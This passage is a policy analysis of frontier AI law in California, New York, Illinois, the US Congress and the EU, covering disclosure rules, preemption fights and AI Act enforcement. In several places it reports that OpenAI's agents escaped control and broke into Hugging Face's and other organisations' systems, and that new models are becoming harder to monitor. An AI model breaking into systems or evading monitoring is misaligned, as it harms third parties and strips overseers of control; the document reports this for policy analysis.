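The veto delayed the disclosure requirements. Companies had to start publishing frameworks in 2026, and the first compulsory audits should begin in Illinois instead of California, two years later than under SB 1047. But the veto defeated the provisions that could have stopped a release or made a violation very expensive. People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary negligence law, but none of the new laws includes SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe.

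Safety advocates can reasonably claim to have influenced the provisions that returned. Wiener and two of SB 1047's three sponsors also worked on SB 53, which follows the structure of the earlier bill in several places. New York then borrowed SB 53's text, and Illinois drew on both states' laws. Without SB 1047, Newsom would probably not have convened his experts in September 2024. He might have wanted some AI law anyway, but it would have been unlikely to combine published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protection for the same class of models.

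The laws also reach beyond the three states. Illinois legislators estimated that these states account for about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Because developers usually release the same model across the country, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) calls the result "essentially a national framework". Congress or the courts could still undo it, and the Trump administration has tried to override such laws.

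### Why AI companies supported the new laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic and OpenAI both spoke well of the RAISE Act when Hochul signed it, and publicly supported Illinois's SB 315, according to the news aggregator particlenews.pages.dev.

Press accounts disagree about OpenAI's earlier position. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes SB 53 as a law the company had opposed, and Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates that opposition to 2024. SB 53 did not exist in 2024, so Engadget probably meant SB 1047. In a 2025 letter that did not name SB 53, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that met federal or European standards as complying with California's. OpenAI was trying to soften state regulation, but its position was still milder than in 2024.

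A sceptic would say that companies supported these laws because they require so little. The largest developers had already promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has said that state laws could become the blueprint for a national standard, and a company that expects national rules has reason to praise the mildest state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that campaigned against Alex Bores when he ran for Congress.

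But a legal duty constrains a company more than a promise with the same text. Before 2026 a company could ignore its own framework without breaking any law written to prevent that. SB 53 also binds companies that care less about safety than Anthropic does, and they can no longer stop publishing their frameworks when it becomes inconvenient. Trade associations opposed SB 813 and criticised SB 315, which suggests that the bills would burden their members. But some of those members are smaller firms or publish open models, so the objections are weak evidence of the burden on OpenAI.

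OpenAI's support for compulsory audits is harder to dismiss than its support for disclosure, because an audit costs money every year and could embarrass a company that has broken its own rules. OpenAI did not support any comparable law in 2024, and it changed its position before the attack on Hugging Face. But the Illinois bill left out the duties in SB 1047 that most threatened OpenAI. Its support shows that a leading developer now accepts audits, but not that it would accept a law that could keep a valuable model off the market.

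Such rules can also encourage companies to promise less, because if a developer can be penalized for breaking its own framework, its lawyers will prefer one that is easy to follow. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, which fits this concern. But the company had already written a separate document to comply with SB 53, so legal risk may not explain the change to its RSP.

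### What SB 53 has changed so far

SB 53 is the only state frontier AI law that developers had to obey in 2026. Its most visible effect is that companies have published the required frameworks, which makes it easier to accuse them of breaking their commitments. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI disagreed with the group's reading of the framework and said it had complied with the law. No penalty under SB 53 has become public.

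The attack on Hugging Face was a more serious test of the law, but Pho reports that state officials said it fell below the reporting threshold. Under the law's definition of a critical safety incident, a developer that loses control of a model must report it only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's servers but hurt no one, so OpenAI apparently had no duty to tell the state.

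Wiener told Pho's newspaper that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. Its definition was broader and included a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, so it might well have covered the attack. Faster reporting would have made little difference to the public here, because OpenAI itself announced the attack on 21 July, soon after learning of its agents' role. It would have mattered more for the other incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, most of which the company did not disclose.

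In August OpenAI asked California to close part of this gap by requiring developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's own security. Both proposals would add duties for OpenAI as well as its competitors, and both address what had gone wrong at OpenAI. But the company made the request about a week before the legislature's session ended, which left little time to pass anything.

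Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will not publish anonymised annual summaries until 2027, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Confidentiality may make companies more willing to report embarrassing events, but it also means the public could not tell in 2026 whether they were reporting all of their incidents or none.

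The state's main action against a frontier developer, its suit against OpenAI, relies on older laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Attorney General Rob Bonta was planning in November 2025 to hire an AI expert and investigative technologists to help enforce California's new AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). A year later, he learned of OpenAI's many losses of control through his own investigation, not through SB 53's reporting system. He also complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

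The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of failing to follow its own internal policies. Under SB 53, a developer can be penalized for breaking its own rules only if they were in its published framework. Unfair competition law is broader because it also covers misleading statements to the public, but its penalties are only $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The Attorney General would have to prove 400 violations against one defendant to match SB 53's $1 million maximum for a single violation.

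## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. The US Constitution places valid federal law above state law, so Congress can bar states from regulating a subject, which is known as preemption. Since 2025, the White House, Republican leaders in Congress and much of the technology industry have repeatedly tried to use preemption against state AI laws. By early December 2026, they had not removed any state law on frontier models, though White House opposition probably helped stop a bill in Utah.

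### Why companies want preemption even without a federal rule

Congress often preempts state rules to replace them with a federal rule. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* gives the example of the Clean Air Act, which sharply limits states' power to set their own emission standards for new vehicles. Congress can also deliberately leave an area unregulated. When it deregulated the airlines, it barred states from regulating fares, routes and services so they could not bring back the controls it had removed.

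An AI company has good reasons to want such a gap. The strictest state can in effect set the rules for the whole country, and the company has to watch 50 legislatures. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law. One act of Congress could override many of them, and if Congress added no rules of its own, the company would have fewer rules to follow.

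The industry argues publicly that state laws are inconsistent. Matt Schruers, who heads CCIA, told a Washington panel in December 2026 that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. He thinks small businesses suffer most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The complaint is weaker for frontier models, because the three states' laws are so similar.

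CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. More than 90% of the estimate therefore depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption.

### Who defeated the ten-year moratorium

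In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. No federal AI law would have replaced them. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort in the Senate, where he made the ban a condition for receiving federal broadband money to satisfy the rules for budget bills.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The margin exaggerates the opposition to it, since Cruz himself voted for removal. Two days earlier he had agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of people's voices and likenesses. Blackburn then abandoned the deal because she found the exemptions too weak. Democrats held 47 seats and needed only four Republicans to strike the provision, so its remaining supporters had little reason to vote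 to keep it.

Blackburn wanted Congress to protect children online before it blocked state AI laws, and her own state had a law against copying musicians' voices. Forty attorneys general from both parties had objected to the House version, and 17 Republican governors opposed the Senate's. Child-safety groups campaigned against the ban, as did populists such as Steve Bannon, who saw it as a favour to big technology companies. AI safety groups also lobbied against it, and Dario Amodei argued publicly that a ten-year ban was too blunt.

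The coalition would probably have won without the safety groups, because the senator whose defection ended the compromise was worried about children and musicians. The safety groups would have struggled to win alone. The vote is therefore weak evidence of the safety groups' influence, although they benefited from it more than most. Newsom signed SB 53 three months later, and the moratorium might have made that law unenforceable.

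House Republican leaders tried again that autumn by seeking to add preemption to the annual defence bill. They gave up in December.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. This applied only to funds from a $42.5 billion internet-access programme that were meant for purposes other than building networks.

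At the signing of the order, Trump said of state approvals, "All you need is one hostile actor," according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). David Sacks, then his AI adviser, defended the order. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to block it, and some of Trump's supporters also opposed it. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

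Butler's objection explains why the order had so little direct effect. An executive order can direct federal officials, but state laws remain in force until Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act three months after the order, and Pritzker signed Illinois's audit law that July. In late April, the Commerce Department still had not published its list of onerous laws, which was due on 11 March, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026).

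Attorney General Pam Bondi created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws on 9 January 2026. She wrote in a memo that it would challenge laws that unconstitutionally regulated interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal regulations or were otherwise illegal, according to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*. The task force appears not to have sued any state itself. The Justice Department has instead supported two lawsuits by Elon Musk's xAI.

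The Colorado case concerned a 2024 law that required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to guard against discrimination, for example in hiring. xAI sued on 9 April, and two weeks later the Justice Department joined the case with its own complaint. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) suggests this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since Trump's order. The department argued that Colorado violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended discrimination while allowing them to discriminate in favour of diversity. Its press statement did not mention the task force, but its complaint cited the policy in the order.

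No court ruled on that argument. Colorado's attorney general temporarily agreed not to enforce the law against xAI, and on 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement. EPIC complained that the new law removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuit may have added pressure, but Colorado politicians were trying to amend and delay the original law before the federal government joined the case.

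In July xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Justice Department filed in support of the company. A federal judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the ban was signed to sue and had not shown it would suffer irreparable harm. He did not consider whether the ban was constitutional, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI appealed on 4 September.

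Neither case involved a frontier safety law. Colorado's law was mainly the work of advocates concerned with bias, and Minnesota's dealt with sexual images. The equal-protection argument would be little use against a disclosure law such as SB 53. The argument that a state law burdens interstate commerce would be more relevant to SB 53, but the federal complaint against Colorado did not make it.

The Federal Trade Commission took another approach on 1 July, when it voted to seek comment on a statement that federal law already overrides conflicting state laws like Colorado's. By then, Colorado had repealed that law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

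The administration had more success with a letter to Utah than with lawsuits. A bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days and respect new whistleblower rights. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Republican majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", and the bill died in the Senate.

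The order of events suggests that the letter influenced Utah's senators, though some may have had doubts already. Utah's Republicans did not punish Fiefia for his defiance. In June he won 69.5 percent of the vote in the party's primary against a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The White House framework of March 2026

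On 20 March the White House asked Congress to preempt state laws that imposed "undue burdens" on AI, which Trump could not do by himself. Its legislative framework also called for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The White House opposed a new federal AI regulator and preferred existing agencies and industry-led standards. States would keep their general laws, including child and consumer protections, and their control over where companies build data centres.

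The exemptions responded to the people who had defeated the moratorium. Blackburn was now drafting her own preemption bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. She offered protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", a list that came from the conservative activist Mike Davis (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*). Her change of position is further evidence that saving frontier safety laws was not why she had opposed the moratorium. Some of the moratorium's other opponents might also accept preemption if Congress protected the interests they cared about.

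Schruers welcomed the framework, while EPIC called it "light on protection". Congress had not turned it into law by December.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft and the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, the House Republican who had called licensing "the wrong path", and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It offered companies a different bargain, relief from state duties in exchange for accepting federal ones. The draft would have barred states for three years from applying laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but states could still have regulated how people used the models.

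The federal duties were heavier than those in any state. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and undergo an audit every six months, and would have faced penalties of up to $1 million a day. The draft also offered the government's testing centre $100 million a year, ten times its budget. But the transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years as well. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) traces much of this to the laws of California and New York and the bill then awaiting signature in Illinois. Advocates' earlier work in the states had therefore given Congress a model, though the draft would have overridden the state laws.

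Two technology trade associations supported the draft. Labour unions and consumer groups rejected it, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned in a letter that companies would use the preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be "the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*).

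AI safety groups also fought the bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) ran advertisements in Trahan's home state, and its president, Brad Carson, complained that the bill turned the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) also quotes Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed preemption.

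Trahan and Obernolte released a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and formally introduced it two days later. They must have settled most of its terms before they knew about the attack. The bill applies only to developers of models above SB 53's computing threshold.

Most importantly, the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use, which no state law lets officials do. The secretary would first have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, though the secretary could renew it with a new finding. A developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

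The largest developers would also have to give a licensed outside assessor access to their records at any time. An assessor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. But the assessor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, and Carson objected that the company would make the initial decision to release the model.

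Critics of the June draft can claim some influence over the new bill. The preemption clause became narrower, and Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the draft, endorsed the result. Trahan called such feedback "a big reason" for the bill's strength, according to a press release published by Capitol Releases. But the bill was worse for the critics in other ways, because it made preemption permanent and dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that an employee could still report a danger to the government but might lose their job for it.

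ARI also objected to the timing. The bill would have overridden state laws as soon as Congress passed it, while the federal system of private assessors would have taken years to build, according to ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. The House had not voted on the bill by December.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risks. Trahan's summary named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the clause's targets, which suggests that it would also override existing laws, despite the word "new".

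On 19 November her office published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which federal law would override weaker state rules but leave more protective ones in force. It had not released the full text by 29 November, so the exact wording of the clause is unknown.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Outline of 19 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states could not do | Apply laws specifically about the development of AI models | Impose new duties on developers in three areas | Apply rules weaker than the federal ones |
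| Duration | Three years | Permanent | Not yet clear |
| Frontier laws of the three states | Overridden | Overridden | In force where they are more protective |

Suppose the final law gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft did. The July clause would stop New York from enforcing its 72-hour deadline. Floor preemption would let New York keep that deadline but would override another state's 30-day deadline. Other state laws would be harder to compare with the federal one. If a state required audits half as often as Congress did but imposed fines ten times as large, a court might have to decide whether the state's law was more protective.

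Safety advocates got the change they had wanted since June. The new outline's wording resembles Carson's complaint about a floor and a ceiling, but these are ordinary legal terms, and unions, state lawmakers and privacy groups had also demanded that strong state laws survive. The timing suggests that the election also contributed. Trahan published the outline 16 days after Democrats won control of both houses of Congress, when she no longer needed a Republican majority's support for her bill.

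The bill may also lose its Republican support because of the change. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to it by the end of November, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. The original bargain offered companies uniform rules in return for audits. Under a federal floor, they would be audited and still face stricter rules in some states, so they would have less reason to support the bill.

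### What the next Congress could pass

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats in January and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even if Democrats all voted together, they would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. Democrats would then need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

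Trump has resisted measures that might hold the industry back, and his administration has wanted preemption from Congress more than anything else. He would have little reason to sign a bill that left strict state laws in force, but overriding those laws to win his signature might lose many Democrats' support. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who joins his party's House leadership in January, does not object to preemption in principle but says he would reject a federal ceiling.

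On 23 July, Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a narrower bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

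Lieu hoped to pass his bill before the new Congress met, but in late November it was still in committee. He introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover a similar attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that companies offer to others, while the attack began in a test that involved an unreleased model. The bill would also be hard to combine with the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which lets the federal government restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the commerce secretary's orders.

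Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House in January with proposals for independently verified safety standards and whistleblower protection.

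Restrictions on chip exports have a better chance of becoming law soon. Lawmakers want to add them to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and giving Chinese developers remote access to them. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill.

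A veto would be less certain to succeed there, since Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of the defence bill. Some safety advocates favour chip controls because the controls limit who can train frontier models, but these advocates could claim little credit if the restrictions passed. The recent momentum came partly from rivalry with China.

A broader AI law looks further away. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers in early December did not agree on whether federal rules should override state ones. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports mandatory audits, told AP that she was more hopeful than a year earlier because the public had become engaged and states were pressuring Congress. At the December panel, neither Butler nor Fiefia expected a comprehensive law within a year.

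Delay suits defenders of the existing state laws, because those laws stay in force if Congress does nothing. It is worse for advocates who want officials to be able to stop dangerous models. Fiefia, now elected to Utah's Senate, plans to bring back the bill that the White House opposed.

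## Delay and enforcement of the European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lets officials take a frontier model off the market, a power that the US Congress was still debating in December 2026. But the EU postponed a large part of the Act in July 2026, so the Act can be used to argue either that safety-minded actors have lost influence or that they have kept it.

### Rules for uses and rules for models

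The Act entered into force in August 2024 and mostly regulates what people do with AI. A system counts as high-risk if, for example, it screens job applicants, scores borrowers or controls a safety function in a medical device. According to a summary by FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, the duties for such systems include risk management, technical records, human oversight and a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

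The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Every developer must document its model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks to the public, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes these models as at least as capable as the most advanced ones. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply, according to EUbusiness.

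Advocates for consumer protection and against bias have the most at stake in the rules for high-risk systems, while people who worry about catastrophe care more about the extra duties for the largest models.

### How the model rules survived in 2023

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the pause letter, lobbied to add them. It argued that the law would otherwise burden small companies that build products on a model and spare the large company that made it. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 probably helped more than any lobbying, and in June 2023 the European Parliament voted for duties on the models themselves.

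That November France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding model rules with codes of conduct that would carry no penalties at first. They argued that the danger lies in how people use AI, not in the technology, and they wanted to protect European developers such as Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Parliament's negotiators refused to give up binding rules. In December the two sides agreed on light duties for every general-purpose model and heavier ones for models above a computing threshold. Few if any European models exceeded the threshold at the time, which made the compromise easier for France and Germany to accept.

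Safety advocates got much of what they wanted, but consumer groups and some small-business associations had also asked for rules on large developers, and Parliament had its own position to defend. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the result was due to the advocates.

### Writing the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties for the largest models only in general terms, so the Commission organised the drafting of a Code of Practice to explain how companies could meet them. Independent experts wrote the Code, and nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, governments and civil society could comment on the drafts. Yoshua Bengio led the experts working on technical safeguards, and Markus Anderljung of GovAI was among those working on companies' internal governance. Developers of large models also had separate workshops with the experts, which some civil society groups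 criticised as privileged access.

The first draft of the Code, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. The third draft, in March 2025, moved risks to fundamental rights onto a list that developers only had to consider. The final Code of 10 July required all signatories with systemic-risk models to examine four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. These revisions were a setback for civil rights groups, but they kept the dangers that AI safety researchers emphasize.

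The Code's safety chapter resembles the frameworks companies had already published, but it adds an outside supervisor. According to European Commission guidance for providers, signatories submit their frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules. They must usually use outside evaluators, and they have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

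Companies that sign the Code also agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Anthropic signed seven months before it dropped a similar general promise from its own policy, so it still has such a commitment in Europe. But each company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, and it would be up to the AI Office to challenge them.

Safety researchers' influence on the Code is unusually easy to document because some of them wrote it. It is harder to determine how much the Code changes what companies do.

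OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had all signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The Trump administration had also objected to the Code that spring. Companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that they comply.

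### The withdrawn directive and the Omnibus

In February 2025, in the week of the Paris summit, the Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. In some cases a court could have presumed that a developer's breach of duty had caused the harm, so the victim would not have had to explain how the model worked. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the text. Negotiations had stalled well before Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, so American pressure is at most part of the explanation. A newer directive on defective products covers software, but victims cannot claim under it for discrimination alone.

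European companies led the campaign to delay the AI Act. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause of both the rules for AI models and the rules for high-risk systems. That September Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written a report on European competitiveness for the Commission, called for a pause of the high-risk rules.

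The Commission at first ruled out any pause. On 19 November 2025 it proposed one as part of a package of changes to digital law, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The resulting law, the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties for high-risk AI systems were due to begin.

| Subject | Before the Omnibus | After the Omnibus |
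|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | Duties from 2 August 2026 | Duties from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Duties from 2 August 2027 | Duties from 2 August 2028 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take steps to support it |
| AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026, with some exceptions |
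| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Required from 2 August 2026 | Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office's powers over products that companies build on their own models | Less clearly defined | Inspections, fines and daily penalties |
| Duties for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Unchanged |

The executives had asked for a 24-month delay. They got 16 months for high-risk uses, 12 for regulated products and none for models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the Omnibus did not suspend or defer the existing model duties. It did make one smaller change affecting them, removing the Commission's power to approve the Code through a formal legal act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the text of the Omnibus, justifies this on the grounds that such codes have "limited legal effect".

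Most of the EU's retreat concerned the AI ethics camp's priorities. The same was true in Britain, where the testing institute stopped working on bias but kept testing for catastrophic risks.

### Did the delay make the rules workable?

Industry argued for the delay on the grounds that companies could not sensibly follow rules whose details did not yet exist. For example, the Act requires a high-risk system to be accurate enough for its purpose, and a manufacturer needs a technical standard to know what that means in practice. The standards were late, and some of the national authorities that would apply the rules were late too. If the duties had begun on time, cautious companies might have kept useful products off the market, and others would have had to guess how to comply. The Omnibus accepts this argument in its preamble, which cites the late standards and authorities as the reason the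 burden was heavier than legislators had expected.

The late standards are a good reason to postpone the duties, but they do not explain the whole law. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that a feature meant only to make a product more convenient no longer counts unless its failure would endanger people or property. This may spare companies pointless paperwork, but the late standards did not make it necessary. The Omnibus also weakened the rule on staff knowledge, which *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide to the amendments, describes as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort.

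The delay can also exempt some systems after the new deadline passes. A company that sells even one unit of a high-risk system before that deadline may generally keep selling that type without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. For example, software for sorting job applicants that first goes on sale in November 2027 could avoid the rules for years.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes the broader idea that countries gain by dropping safety rules to win a race. Abiri notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead gained by dropping rules would soon disappear. He also argues that clear rules attract investment, while uncertain liability paralyses companies. His point about uncertainty partly supports the European companies, which were complaining that they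 had duties but no standards for meeting them. The Omnibus does not fit the race he describes well, because it left the rules for the most advanced models in place.

### The Commission's powers and staff

On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the model rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to reduce a risk and restrict the model's sale in Europe. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, while California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. But developers do not need the Commission's permission to release a model, so the strongest of these powers are likely to matter only after a problem has appeared.

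In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Britain's institute has more technical staff than that unit, but no legal powers. Only the preamble to the Omnibus says the Commission should give the AI Office enough people and money, and it leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process.

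The office can also consult a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, whose appointment was announced in the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Its chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a Cambridge researcher who has long worked on catastrophic risks. A simple majority of the panel can send the Commission an alert about a model. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that an alert allows the Commission to evaluate the model and can lead it to impose the extra duties for systemic risk. Safety-minded researchers in the United States have no comparable way to prompt a federal investigation.

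### How the Commission has used its powers

The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received them. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, those companies had not published detailed summaries of their training data. This mainly concerns copyright owners, so the number of companies overstates the attention to severe risks. In separate requests, the Commission asked developers of advanced models about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

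OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily given the AI Office documents after their agents broke into other organisations' systems. The office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 November it sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

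The November questions also covered reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. According to the European Commission, the Scientific Panel had held a special meeting on that subject and on loss of control four weeks earlier. The panel may have prompted the question, but the subject was also in the news because OpenAI had dismissed researchers who had worked on it.

Both companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. By early December the Commission had not announced any model evaluation, sales restriction or fine under the model rules.

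### What companies have changed

There is little evidence so far that these powers have made companies more cautious. No European official ordered OpenAI's two-week training pause, which ended before the first requests went out. The requests about training data suggest that some companies had ignored the Act for its first year, although those with only older models had until 2027 to publish summaries of that data.

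Incident reporting is the best evidence of a change in conduct. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents to the AI Office, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). California's law apparently did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. But Virkkunen added that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some incidents from the press. She thought the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing.

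Three nonprofits, joined by Stuart Russell and others, complained in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. Uuk reports that they asked the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, such as how much computing power was used in training. Without that capacity, a company could underreport and the AI Office might not find out.

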